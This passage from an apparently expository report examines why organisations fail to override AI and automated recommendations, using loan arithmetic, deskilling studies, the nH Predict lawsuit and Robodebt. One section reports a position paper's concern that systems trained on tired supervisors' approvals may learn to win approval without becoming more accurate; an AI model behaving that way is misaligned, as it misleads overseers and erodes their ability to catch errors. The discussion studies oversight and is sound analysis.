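The bank would gain from an override at any of the first four stages, but the person deciding has reason to make one only at the first two, even though the evidence is five times as strong at stage 4 as at stage 1. Employees who cared less about the bank's money would stop overriding at an earlier stage, and those who did not care about it at all would never override.

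The table also shows how likely an error must be before the person should override the recommendation. This threshold is the sum of the bank's costs and the personal cost, divided by *L*. It is about 4% at stage 1, 6% at stage 2, 14% at stage 3 and 40% at stage 4. The actual probability of error also rises, but from stage 3 onwards it is below the threshold.

At stage 5, no evidence would justify an override. Even if the officer were certain that the firm would default, demanding early repayment would cost 90,000 euros and save only 60,000. The bank should let the loan run, although the recommendation was probably wrong.

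In this illustration, nobody will stop a doubtful loan later, even if a reviewer at stage 1 or 2 approved it believing that someone with better information would. The committee and the payment officer both have a personal reason to let the loan continue, and by the time the monitoring officer sees the missed repayment, the bank has a good reason to let it continue too.

### What would change the result

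A committee member at stage 3 would have reason to vote against the loan if the personal cost of doing so fell from 30,000 euros to less than 15,000. The bank might lower that cost by expecting members to justify approvals as carefully as refusals.

Stage 4 is harder because the bank gains only 2,500 euros from an override, so the officer's personal cost would have to fall almost to zero. Lowering the reversal cost would help more. Suppose the loan contract let the bank withhold instalments if the firm lost a major customer, and this cut the bank's reversal cost from 60,000 to 20,000 euros. An override would then gain the bank 42,500 euros, slightly more than the officer's personal cost of 40,000. Halving the personal cost as well would give the officer a clear reason to override.

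Getting evidence earlier makes a larger difference than either change. If the committee learned at stage 3 that the customer was leaving, *p* would be 0.25 while *L* was still 400,000. The bank would gain 75,000 by refusing the loan, or 45,000 after subtracting the personal cost. One stage later, the same news is worth only 2,500 to the bank. A call to the firm's main customers before the committee meets could be worth far more than an excellent monitoring report after the bank has paid.

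At stage 4, the override is worthwhile for the bank if the probability of error is 25% but not if it is 23%, and few officers could estimate it that precisely. The stage 5 result is less sensitive to this probability but depends heavily on how much the bank can recover. If the firm owned property that raised *L* to 200,000, demanding early repayment would gain the bank 30,000.

The safer borrower matters most because, without one, refusing a sound loan would cost the bank the 30,000 profit used in earlier examples. An override would then lose money on average at every stage. Before stage 5, the loan is more likely than not to be sound, and at stage 5, stopping costs too much. A bank that left out lost profits would therefore encourage its staff to refuse loans it should make.

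### When it is right to continue

The calculation so far compares stopping now with never stopping, but an organisation can often wait, learn more and then decide. Economists call this a real option, a right to continue a project later without having to. This option can justify spending more on a project that would not be worth completing on current evidence.

Suppose the bank has paid the manufacturing firm 500,000 euros when the firm's largest customer leaves. The firm is bidding for a replacement contract, has a 30% chance of winning it, and will know the result in three months. If the bank stops now, it can sell the firm's collateral and recover 200,000. If it commits to paying the other 500,000 whatever happens, it will get back the full million if the firm wins and 300,000 if it loses. Leaving interest aside, the bank would recover 510,000 on average after paying another 500,000, a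 net 10,000, so it should prefer to stop and take the 200,000.

But the bank could also pay one instalment of 50,000 euros to keep the firm running until the result. If the firm wins, the bank pays the remaining 450,000 and gets back the million, a gain of 550,000 from that point. If the firm loses, the bank stops and recovers 180,000, a little less than it could have recovered three months earlier. In thousands of euros, the value of waiting is

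0.3 × 550 + 0.7 × 180 − 50 = 241.

This is 41,000 more than the bank would recover by stopping now. The extra payment is justified even though the firm will probably fail, and the argument does not depend on the 500,000 already spent.

The argument assumes that the bank will stop if the firm loses the bid. If the bank pays the remaining 450,000 anyway, it ends up 330,000 worse off. If the chance of this is more than about 18%, stopping now is the better choice. The findings at Sony Ericsson suggest that organisations find it hard to stop even when a process gives them regular opportunities, which is a reason not to use real options too freely. A stopping rule can make the assumption more credible if people follow it.

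Some companies stop projects late and seem to benefit from it. Klingebiel and Rammer, in *Resource Allocation Strategy for Innovation Portfolio Management*, found that running a broad range of innovation projects improved performance more in firms that were selective at later stages. Their later work, *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (2021), found that firms that drop projects during development also run more of them. Running more projects probably makes it easier for managers to move staff and money elsewhere, and to remember that a weak project takes resources from the others. Both studies compare firms, so they do not prove that dropping projects caused the better results.

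A gate can also offer choices besides continuing or cancelling. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2017), in *Assessment of Back Up Plan Delay and Waiver*, consider delaying a project, waiving a requirement or preparing a back-up plan. For the payment officer, holding back one instalment until the firm supplies new accounts may cost much less than cancelling the loan, and the accounts may provide the evidence needed for a later override. The delay preserves the option to override only if the bank really reconsiders the loan when the accounts arrive.

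Stopping a project too early also does harm, but this mistake, like refusing a sound loan, is hard to see. *Get fat fast* warns that gates may eliminate projects that would have succeeded, particularly when companies initially underestimate how much work a project will need. Nickel and colleagues note that a company often recognises such a mistake only when a competitor succeeds or the market changes.

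In two experiments with a total of 302 participants, Nickel and colleagues studied how having continued a failing project or abandoned a promising one affected innovation managers' later decisions. The first mistake made managers expect to regret continuing again, which reduced escalation among those less concerned with avoiding losses. The second made them expect to regret stopping, which increased escalation among those strongly focused on gains. If bank officers react in the same way, one who recently overrode an AI system and was wrong may let its next bad recommendation stand, even if the two cases are unrelated.

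An organisation cannot identify escalation just by looking for projects that continued and then failed. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a computer model of repeated funding decisions that produced what looked like escalation, even though nobody in the model made an error. In the bidding example, the bank would be right to pay the extra 50,000 euros even though it would lose that money most of the time.

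A fair judgement depends on what people knew when they decided. Continuing was justified if the expected benefits exceeded the costs still to come, including the value of waiting for better information. It was escalation if the case for continuing relied on money already spent, the wish to finish, or a promise to stop that nobody intended to keep. To tell the difference afterwards, the bank needs a record of the figures the officer used and the result that would have led them to stop the loan.

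## How organisations come to depend on the system and defend it

An organisation that uses an AI system for thousands of cases gradually reorganises itself around it. It employs fewer people to do the work by hand, those who remain get less practice, and managers set targets assuming that most recommendations will stand. These changes make an override harder even in a new case on which nobody has spent any money. Admitting an error in one case also has more serious consequences, because the same error may have affected thousands of others.

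### Fewer reviewers with less practice

Suppose ten analysts handle 40 benefit claims a day, which gives them two hours for each. The agency buys an AI system and keeps two analysts for the same 40 claims, so each claim now gets 24 minutes. The analysts can still spend an hour on a few doubtful cases. But if the system deteriorates and half the claims need an hour's checking, those checks alone will take 20 hours a day, and the two analysts have only 16. An agency that staffs for a working system has no spare capacity when the system fails, and it cannot quickly rehire the eight analysts who left.

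The remaining staff may also become less skilled. The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, in which Budzyń and colleagues followed four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Working without the AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it, but in only 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. With the margin of error, the drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

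The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and it did not randomise which patients were examined without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors were busier because the number of examinations had risen sharply. Three months is also a short time for specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to the AI's prompts and paid less attention without them, which would probably be easier to correct than a lost skill.

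Even a modest loss of skill can make human review useless. In the earlier example of a benefits agency, three reviewers who were each right 70% of the time had good grounds to override an AI that was right 80% of the time, but only when all three doubted it. If their accuracy fell to 60%, the odds that the recommendation was right would be

4 × (0.4 / 0.6)³ ≈ 1.2 to 1

even when all three doubted it. The agency would still be paying three people to review each claim, but they would never have good enough grounds to change the outcome.

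Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. An agent produces more plans, explanations and actions than its supervisor can read, so the supervisor starts approving them without much thought. The supervisor also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to recognise a bad result. New employees may never acquire this knowledge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, noting that operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as machines become able to do more.

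Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. Tired supervisors tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training may produce more of them. The system could then get better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. This loop would matter less for a credit model trained on whether borrowers repaid, because the repayment record does not depend on how carefully an analyst reviewed the score.

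Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to AI agents, because a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. Better explanations may not solve the problem, because reviewers need the same weakened skills to assess them. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that detailed explanations can also overload reviewers and make them more likely to defer.

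*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new measurements. Part of its evidence is developers' own accounts of how dull supervision has become, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Losing a skill can also be acceptable if the system does the work better, as long as enough people can still tell when it no longer does.

### How a group can stop checking

People may also stop checking AI output while they still have the skill to check it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how this could happen. Each player in the model uses AI at work and can either use it responsibly, checking the output where necessary, or delegate, accepting the output with little scrutiny to produce more.

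There are four possible payoffs. Someone who delegates while the other player checks receives *T*, and the one who checks alone receives *S*. Each receives *R* if both check and *P* if both delegate. Hila assumes that

*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*,

which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both checked.

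Hila gives no values for these payoffs, so this example uses invented ones. Two caseworkers share responsibility for their unit's accuracy. Checking takes the caseworker who does it three hours and saves each of them two hours of complaints and rework. The table gives the first caseworker's net gain in hours.

| | Second caseworker checks | Second caseworker delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First caseworker checks | 1 | −1 |
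| First caseworker delegates | 2 | 0 |

Each of the two caseworkers is an hour better off delegating than checking, whatever the other does. So both delegate and gain nothing, although each would have gained an hour if both had checked.

In Hila's model, people move towards delegation gradually. After each use, they adjust their habits based on how much they trust the system, which errors they have noticed and how tiring it is to check. People who check less notice fewer errors, so they have less reason to start checking again. As more people delegate, those who still check fall behind in output and feel pressure to delegate too. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in.

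Lock-in can persist even as the work gets worse. In a simplified version of Hila's formula, people compare the quality of their work with the effort it takes. Suppose delegated work scores 80 for quality and takes two hours, while checked work scores 90 and takes three. Delegation yields 40 points an hour, compared with 30 for checking. If errors spread and the quality of delegated work falls to 66, delegation still yields 33 points an hour, so nobody has a reason to go back to checking. The full formula adds a benefit from working the same way as everyone else, which makes a return even less likely.

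Hila also describes groups in which a stubborn minority keeps checking, and notes that lock-in may break down once errors become common. The prediction of lock-in depends mostly on the assumed ranking of payoffs, which Hila does not support with data. That ranking may not hold in an office where colleagues see each other's work every day, since people cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other again. An employer can also change the payoffs. If the unit credited each caseworker with two hours for checking, both would check. A target that rewards speed or agreement with the system would make checking even less attractive.

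### Targets and the nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth treated the predictions as a target and wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length.

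A target like this limits overrides even if the rules let staff depart from any prediction. Suppose a care coordinator has 100 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, or 1,700 days in total. If the target applies to the total, she can add 17 days, enough to give three patients five more days each. She can give a fourth the same extension only by missing the target or shortening someone else's stay. Her decision about that patient therefore depends on how many others she has already helped.

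Patients and the estates of patients who had died sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny coverage in breach of their insurance terms, according to midpage's summary of the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they say the companies used the tool in place of the claims review that customers had paid for. In the original complaint, they also alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

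If those figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Appeals would then correct very few of the wrong denials, and the company could lose almost every appeal without changing how it used the tool. The reversal rate would not show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

These are allegations, and UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The court has allowed claims for breach of the insurance terms to proceed but held that federal Medicare law displaces several claims under state law. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm, according to Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026). The parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025) notes that UnitedHealth still reserves the arguments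 that Medicare law bars the whole case, that the plaintiffs did not complete the required appeals, and that they sued the wrong party.

The case was still at an early stage on 4 September 2026, when UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not yet made any finding on whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage or whether staff faced penalties for departing from it. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action.

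### When one reversal implies thousands

Some overrides affect only one case. If an analyst refuses a recommended loan because the borrower has just lost its largest customer, the bank need not reconsider other loans. But if she refuses it because the model misreads a common type of account, every similar decision is in doubt. An organisation can avoid that conclusion by correcting the individual case and ignoring the reason for the override.

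It may even have a financial motive to continue with a system that it would not adopt today. Suppose an agency has wrongly collected 100 million euros and could collect another 50 million next year, at an administrative cost of 20 million. If it admits the error, it must repay the 100 million. If it continues, there is an 80% chance that a court will make it repay everything. In millions of euros, its expected result is

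50 − 20 − 0.8 × 150 = −90.

Continuing therefore costs 10 million less than admitting the error. An agency that had collected nothing so far would expect to lose 10 million by starting the same scheme, so it would not start. The two agencies decide differently only because the first has past errors to hide.

An accountant with no attachment to the scheme would reach the same figures, so this is not the sunk-cost effect, although it can look like it. The calculation leaves out the people who pay money they do not owe and the agency's duty to obey the law, so it explains why the agency is tempted to continue but does not justify continuing. It also assumes that stopping means admitting the error. Stopping quietly would be cheaper still, at an expected 80 million, but people might then ask why the agency had stopped.

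### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government defending an automated system despite repeated warnings. It began in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services ran it, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law and policy.

The system compared people's tax records with the income they had declared while on benefits. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, it spread the income their employer had reported evenly over the period, which was often a whole year. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no work. The system would divide her 26,000 dollars across the year's 26 fortnights, at 1,000 dollars each. She would then appear to have hidden income while on benefits, and the department would bill her for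 an overpayment that never happened.

Robodebt used a fixed arithmetic rule rather than a model that had learned from data. Critics could demonstrate the rule's error with a payslip, whereas an error in a learned model may be much harder to find. The rule also failed in the same way every time, so one legal ruling cast doubt on every debt that rested on income averaging. A learned model's errors may have less in common. The case is therefore evidence about how organisations defend automated systems, but it provides little evidence about whether people defer to AI advice.

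The government's savings depended on having few people check the results. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview chapter in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The new plan covered 866,857, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

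The overview and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) together show who received which warnings and how much the government had committed by then.

| Date | Who received the warning | What they learned | What the government had committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Officials in both departments | Lawyers at Social Services doubted that averaging was lawful, and over 95% of averaged debts in an analysis by Human Services differed from manual calculations | Staff time on an idea |
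| Early 2015 | Senior officials and the social services minister | The plan would need new legislation | Permission to develop the plan |
| Mid-2015 | Managers at Human Services | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond | A budget package expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Ministers, both departments and the public | People were receiving wrong debts, and the media reported a suicide | 20,000 letters a week, and averaged debts for 99,404 people |
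| March 2017 | Human Services | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | A public defence of the scheme by ministers |
| August 2018 | Social Services | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that the practice was not permissible | Nearly two years of automated debt notices |
| September 2019 | Human Services, by then renamed Services Australia | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | Four years of debts under the scheme |

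The government could have stopped the scheme most easily in early 2015, before it had counted on the savings or billed anyone. Cabinet had to approve the plan at that point, but officials at Human Services had removed the references to averaging from the proposal, which went to Cabinet with a statement that the way income was assessed would not change. Ministers who had not worked on the plan did not know it included averaging, so they had no reason to object.

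By January 2017 the evidence was much stronger, but the government had announced the savings and publicly defended the scheme. The minister for human services made the system easier to use and added a manual step before it could use averaging to calculate a debt. This added a person to the process but didn't change the rule they applied. In later versions of the scheme, between 52% and 66% of debt calculations still used averaging.

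Outside reviewers did not stop the scheme either. Officials at Social Services withheld their 2014 legal advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. They later handed it over, falsely claiming that the plan had since changed. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited the report as proof. Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC, whose nearly finished report described the scheme's deficiencies. The Royal Commission concluded that the department's head had decided not to have it completed.

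### Why winning an appeal changed so little

People who received a debt notice could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several won because averaging did not prove what they had earned. Each win overrode the system for only one debt.

Human Services followed the tribunal's orders in the cases it lost and kept using averaging in all the others. It did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where rulings were public, unlike those at the first tier. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and that not appealing had shielded the government from bad publicity. Someone who received a debt notice in 2018 had no easy way to learn that others had already won on the same argument.

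The department tried a similar approach in court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging had no legal basis in her case. The department recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. In November, as part of a settlement, a second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. By then the Solicitor-General had given the same advice. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month, and later refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled 1.751 billion dollars in debts.

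The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended publishing important first-tier decisions. Both measures would make it harder for the agency to keep losing cases without reconsidering the rule at issue.

### Escalation or something simpler

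Escalation of commitment could explain why the government persisted with Robodebt, and even went on the attack, after clear evidence of failure. There are also simpler explanations, some of which fit particular stages better.

Budget pressure explains the launch well, because the minister wanted savings and officials knew it. The Royal Commission also concluded that the focus on savings meant "it was never an option to stop" when the online system ran into trouble in 2016. Budget pressure explains the later years less well, because by then it was clear that the scheme would never save as much as promised and that it needed many extra staff. Even so, cancelling it would have immediately left a gap in the budget, and a smaller saving may have seemed better than none.

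Legal exposure became more important as the debts accumulated. The commission inferred that senior officials avoided independent legal advice because it would probably confirm that the scheme was unlawful, with consequences for their careers. This personal risk of an override is separate from any financial motive the agency had to avoid refunds. The financial motive is possible but not established, because the overview and the summary do not describe anyone comparing the cost of refunds with the cost of continuing.

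Concealment partly explains why the warnings had so little effect, but corrupt officials were not responsible for all of it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: a general manager at Human Services who intentionally misled Social Services in 2015, and a deputy secretary at Social Services who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, but that does not mean they acted well. The Royal Commission had criticised a larger group.

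The deception in 2015 is hard to explain as escalation, because the scheme had not yet started, let alone failed. Escalation is more plausible from 2017, when ministers and officials had to choose between defending their earlier statements and withdrawing them. The clearest example is the chief lawyer at Human Services, one of the four people the anti-corruption investigation cleared. In the Royal Commission's account, if she had given sound advice in 2018, people would have asked why she had not given it in 2017. Each time she stayed silent, it became harder to speak up later, which resembles entrapment. However, she may have been motivated by fear of blame rather than a need to believe that she had been right.

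The responsibility effect predicts that people who had no part in the original decision will find it easier to stop. A new head of Human Services arrived in 2017 and asked the chief lawyer whether the department had made an error, and the lawyer said it had not. A new minister also received assurances that the scheme was legally sound. In 2019 the new head persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a report, although her department also sought the Solicitor-General's advice that led to the end of averaging. Although she had no original decision to defend, she relied for more than a year on the judgement of people who did.

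## Giving the later decision to someone else

The first remedy that escalation research suggests is to have someone other than the person who approved a course of action decide whether to continue it. In the loan example, the bank would give the manufacturing firm's file to an officer who had no part in approving the loan. A change of leadership did not stop Robodebt, but researchers have tested the remedy more systematically in banks and in experiments. None of these tests involved an AI recommendation.

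### Banks that changed their managers

Barry Staw, whose 1976 experiment began this research, later looked for the same effect in real loans. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Senior executive turnover at a bank predicted how much it set aside for loan losses and how much bad debt it wrote off. Loan losses did not predict turnover, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that banks with bad loans were dismissing their managers.

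The result fits the idea that new executives have no old decisions to defend, but it also fits a less psychological explanation. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, point out that rational managers may simply start with different opinions of a loan and revise them slowly. Suppose the manager who granted a loan put the odds of repayment at 4 to 1, which is why she granted it, while her successor would have put them at 1 to 1. The borrower then misses a payment, which is three times as likely with a loan that will fail as with one that will be repaid. The odds of repayment fall to

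4 × (1 / 3) ≈ 1.3 to 1

for the first manager, and to 0.33 to 1 for her successor. She still expects the bank to get its money back and he does not, so he writes the loan off, although neither is protecting a reputation.

Executives also rarely leave at random. A bank may appoint a new chief executive because its owners already want to clean up the loan book. Government-controlled banks in India avoid this problem because their chief executives must retire at a fixed age, whatever state the loans are in. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (Tantri, 2024) found that banks whose chief executive changed during a crisis were less likely to bail out insolvent borrowers, and that this made credit allocation more efficient. This is stronger evidence than the California study that replacing the executive changed the lending, but it doesn't show whether the newcomers had less to defend, held different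 beliefs, or expected people to blame the losses on their predecessors.

New managers can also be too cautious. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, which used the same kind of forced retirement in India, found that new chief executives set aside more for future losses and reduced lending, and that their banks' share prices then fell. Investors may have thought that the banks were turning away sound borrowers along with bad ones. The study found that neither political lending nor evergreening (lending more to a failing borrower so that the old loan looks sound) explained the results. The two Indian findings are compatible, since caution is more useful in a crisis, when more borrowers are insolvent.

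### Praise and blame at an engineering company

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the remedy on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm, using a case that the firm's management had helped to write. In the case, the firm has authorised $100,000 to win an order worth $1 million. It has spent $60,000, and the customer will probably buy from a competitor. The employee can stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing loses $80,000 on average and stopping loses $60,000, so the employee should stop.

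Half of the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Some in each group also read that the person responsible had shown good judgement despite the disappointing result. The rest read that this person's judgement had been poor and that the outcome could be viewed as a disaster. The table gives the number who chose to continue.

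| Who authorised the spending | Judgement described as good | Judgement described as poor |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of the people who had authorised the spending continued it, against 45% of those who had inherited it, so changing the person made little difference. Successors continued less often than the original decision-makers if the company excused the first decision. When the company criticised that decision, successors continued somewhat more often, though this difference could be due to chance.

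Barton and colleagues concluded that a company may do better to keep the original managers and be blunt about disappointing results. One hypothetical case is weak evidence for this. The wording of the options changed along with the feedback, so criticised employees read about losses while praised employees read about money saved or earned back. Either the wording or the feedback could have caused the effect. The employees also had accurate figures. In a real company, a manager who expects criticism can keep the bad figures out of the file, which the experiment could not detect.

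### When people expect to lose the decision

*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced commercial lenders' escalation of commitment to borrowers. But some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating when the organisation might step in, and escalated their commitment to those borrowers. If a downgrade brings in a supervisor or a new officer, a lender who wants to keep the account has a reason to leave the rating unchanged.

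Routine rotation had the opposite effect on reporting at another commercial bank. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) reports that the bank's loan officers tended to withhold bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, they wrote more accurate reports that included more bad news, because a problem damages an officer's career more if a successor exposes it than if the officer has already admitted it.

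The difference may lie in what triggers the change of officer. If a downgrade triggers it, the officer can prevent it by keeping quiet about a problem, whereas under scheduled rotation the problem is left for the next officer to find. This is an inference from comparing two banks, but it favours fixed rotation dates over reassignment after bad news. An AI system might also make a downgrade harder to avoid, because the bank can recalculate a borrower's score without asking the officer, provided the data comes from elsewhere.

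A change of decision-maker can even worsen the first decision. *Does changing decision-makers in midstream inhibit initial cost underestimates for capital projects?* (American Accounting Association) describes an experiment by Brüggen and Luft with 84 business students. In each of seven rounds, two subordinates proposed projects to a superior, who funded one of them. Subordinates had private information about their project's cost, which was between 70 and 90 experimental dollars, and could win the funding by naming a lower figure. Halfway through each round, the actual cost was revealed and a superior decided whether to continue.

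Subordinates understated their costs by an average of $3.66 when they knew the same superior would make both decisions, and by $5.22 when they knew a different superior would make the later one. The gap appeared in every round. The new superiors were more sceptical at the later stage, as escalation theory predicts. But this made later funding less certain, so subordinates had less to gain from a reputation for honest forecasts and concentrated on getting through the first decision.

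The students were playing for small payments, and the experiment took about an hour. If the same thing happens in a bank, an analyst who expects a strict officer they don't know to review the loan next year, at the payment stage, could write a more flattering memo for the committee. The credit model's score would be the same whoever did that review.

### Successors who take on the commitment

Some successors behave as if the failed decision had been their own. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009), 55 students did Staw's investment exercise. They were told that another student, "BG", had put 5 million dollars into a division that then did badly. Students asked to imagine BG's thoughts and feelings gave the division more of the next 10 million than students told to stay objective, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations. In a second experiment, 54 students reviewed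 an employee whom someone else had hired and who had performed poorly. Those who had first written about a day in the hiring manager's life from his point of view awarded the employee more pay and holiday.

In the third experiment, 33 economics students wrote about a time when they had worked either with others or alone, and then did the investment exercise with no mention of the predecessor's feelings. Those who had written about working with others invested 0.96 standard deviations more in the failing division. They also felt worse about themselves after reading the results of a choice they had not made, which partly accounted for the extra investment.

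These samples are so small that a study of this size would fail to detect the effect nearly half the time, even if it were as large as in the first two experiments. Three successes in a row therefore suggest that the measured effects are probably too large. Gunia and colleagues also compared successors only with other successors. Sympathy seems to reduce the benefit of changing the decision-maker, but the experiments don't show whether a sympathetic successor persists as much as the person who made the original choice. The researchers advise bringing in true outsiders, but in most organisations the natural successor is a colleague from the same department who knows the predecessor.

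Professional basketball provides a test outside the laboratory. NBA teams take turns picking new players, and earlier research had found that players picked early got more playing time than their performance justified. Camerer and Weber examined 229 players picked between 1986 and 1991. After allowing for what a player's draft position predicted about his ability, they found an effect about half as large, and only in his second and third years. They also expected the effect to disappear when a player was traded, because his new team had not picked him and had no choice of its own to justify. They found no reliable sign that it did. The estimate may have been too imprecise to detect a change, or the new team may have treated an early pick as evidence of talent, much as a new loan officer might treat a high score in the file.

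Keeping the same person can be the better choice when the first decision included a clear account of what would happen next. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the initial information about a project as a real option, to be continued or dropped later. People who had been involved from the start then saw bad news as more negative and more important than newcomers did, and escalated their commitment less. In the manufacturing firm's case, a committee member who approved the loan on the understanding that everything depended on a replacement contract will know what it means when the firm loses the bid, while a new officer may see the loss as one disappointing item among many.

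### When the first choice came from an AI system

A successor usually has no earlier choice to defend and often has different beliefs about the case. Both advantages may shrink when an AI system made the original recommendation. The first analyst may feel less need to defend a loan she attributes to the model, since players in the poker experiments persisted less with a computer's bets than with their own. The new officer reads the same score and explanation, and may come to favour the loan for the same reasons. If the preference effect extends to machine advice, he will persist with the loan much as she would have.

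In the earlier example, the successor wrote off the loan because he started from odds of 1 to 1. If he first reads a recommendation from a system that is right 80% of the time, he starts from 4 to 1. After the missed payment his odds fall to 1.3 to 1, the same as his predecessor's, so he makes the same decision.

If the system is that accurate for loans like this one, his odds of 1.3 to 1 are correct, and ignoring the score would throw away useful evidence. The errors come from counting the score twice. If he also treats the first analyst's signature as a separate opinion that is right 70% of the time, his odds rise to 3.1 to 1, even though the analyst only agreed with the score. He may also judge the missed payment too leniently because he already likes the loan.

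All of this is inference from research on people who chose for themselves or took over from other people. An experiment could test it directly by having participants manage a loan that starts to fail, with real money at stake and odds that the researchers can calculate, as in the poker studies. Half would have approved the loan themselves and half would take it over. Within each half, some would see the AI system's original recommendation and its explanation, and the rest would see only the facts about the borrower. The researchers would measure how much each person favoured the loan before the bad news arrived, and whether they kept funding it afterwards.

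If the inference is right, successors who saw the recommendation would persist nearly as much as the original decision-makers, and successors who did not see it would persist less. If both groups of successors were equally willing to stop, changing the person would be enough. Another group could receive the same text labelled as a colleague's advice, to test whether it matters that a machine produced it. The experiment would need about 175 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations four times out of five, whereas the experiments by Gunia and colleagues had fewer than 30 in each group.

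### Review units and rotation

Banks already have a standard way of separating the two decisions, which is a loan-review unit that does not lend. Examiners using the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Exam Manual* (2020) check whether this unit is independent of the lending side, and whether it reports its results first to a person or committee that is also independent. They also ask how the bank picks loans for review and what happens to an officer who withholds one. These questions bear on the behaviour McNamara and colleagues found, because a unit that reviews only the loans lenders refer to it will miss the ones they are protecting. A unit that relies on an AI system's warnings will similarly miss the problem loans the system fails to flag.

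Some banks go further and take a failing loan away from its original officer. Under the template in *Problem Loan Policy* (2024), from the industry association RMA, a special assets department updates the risk ratings of the problem loans assigned to it and recommends changes to their terms. The department costs money, and its staff usually receive a case late and must learn it from the file. At the approval stage of the five-stage loan illustration, the bank stood to gain 15,000 euros from an override, so an independent reviewer with a personal cost of 5,000 would have made the one that the committee member avoided. The same reviewer would not have stopped the loan at the payment stage, where the gain was 2,500, and should not have stopped it at the monitoring stage.

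Rotation needs no extra department, but it loses knowledge. *Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar) found that borrowers whose loan officer was on leave were less likely to get a new loan from the bank and more likely to miss payments or default. These effects were smaller when the bank could expect the absence. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025) found that high staff turnover made banks riskier and worse at producing information about borrowers, especially when experienced loan officers left.

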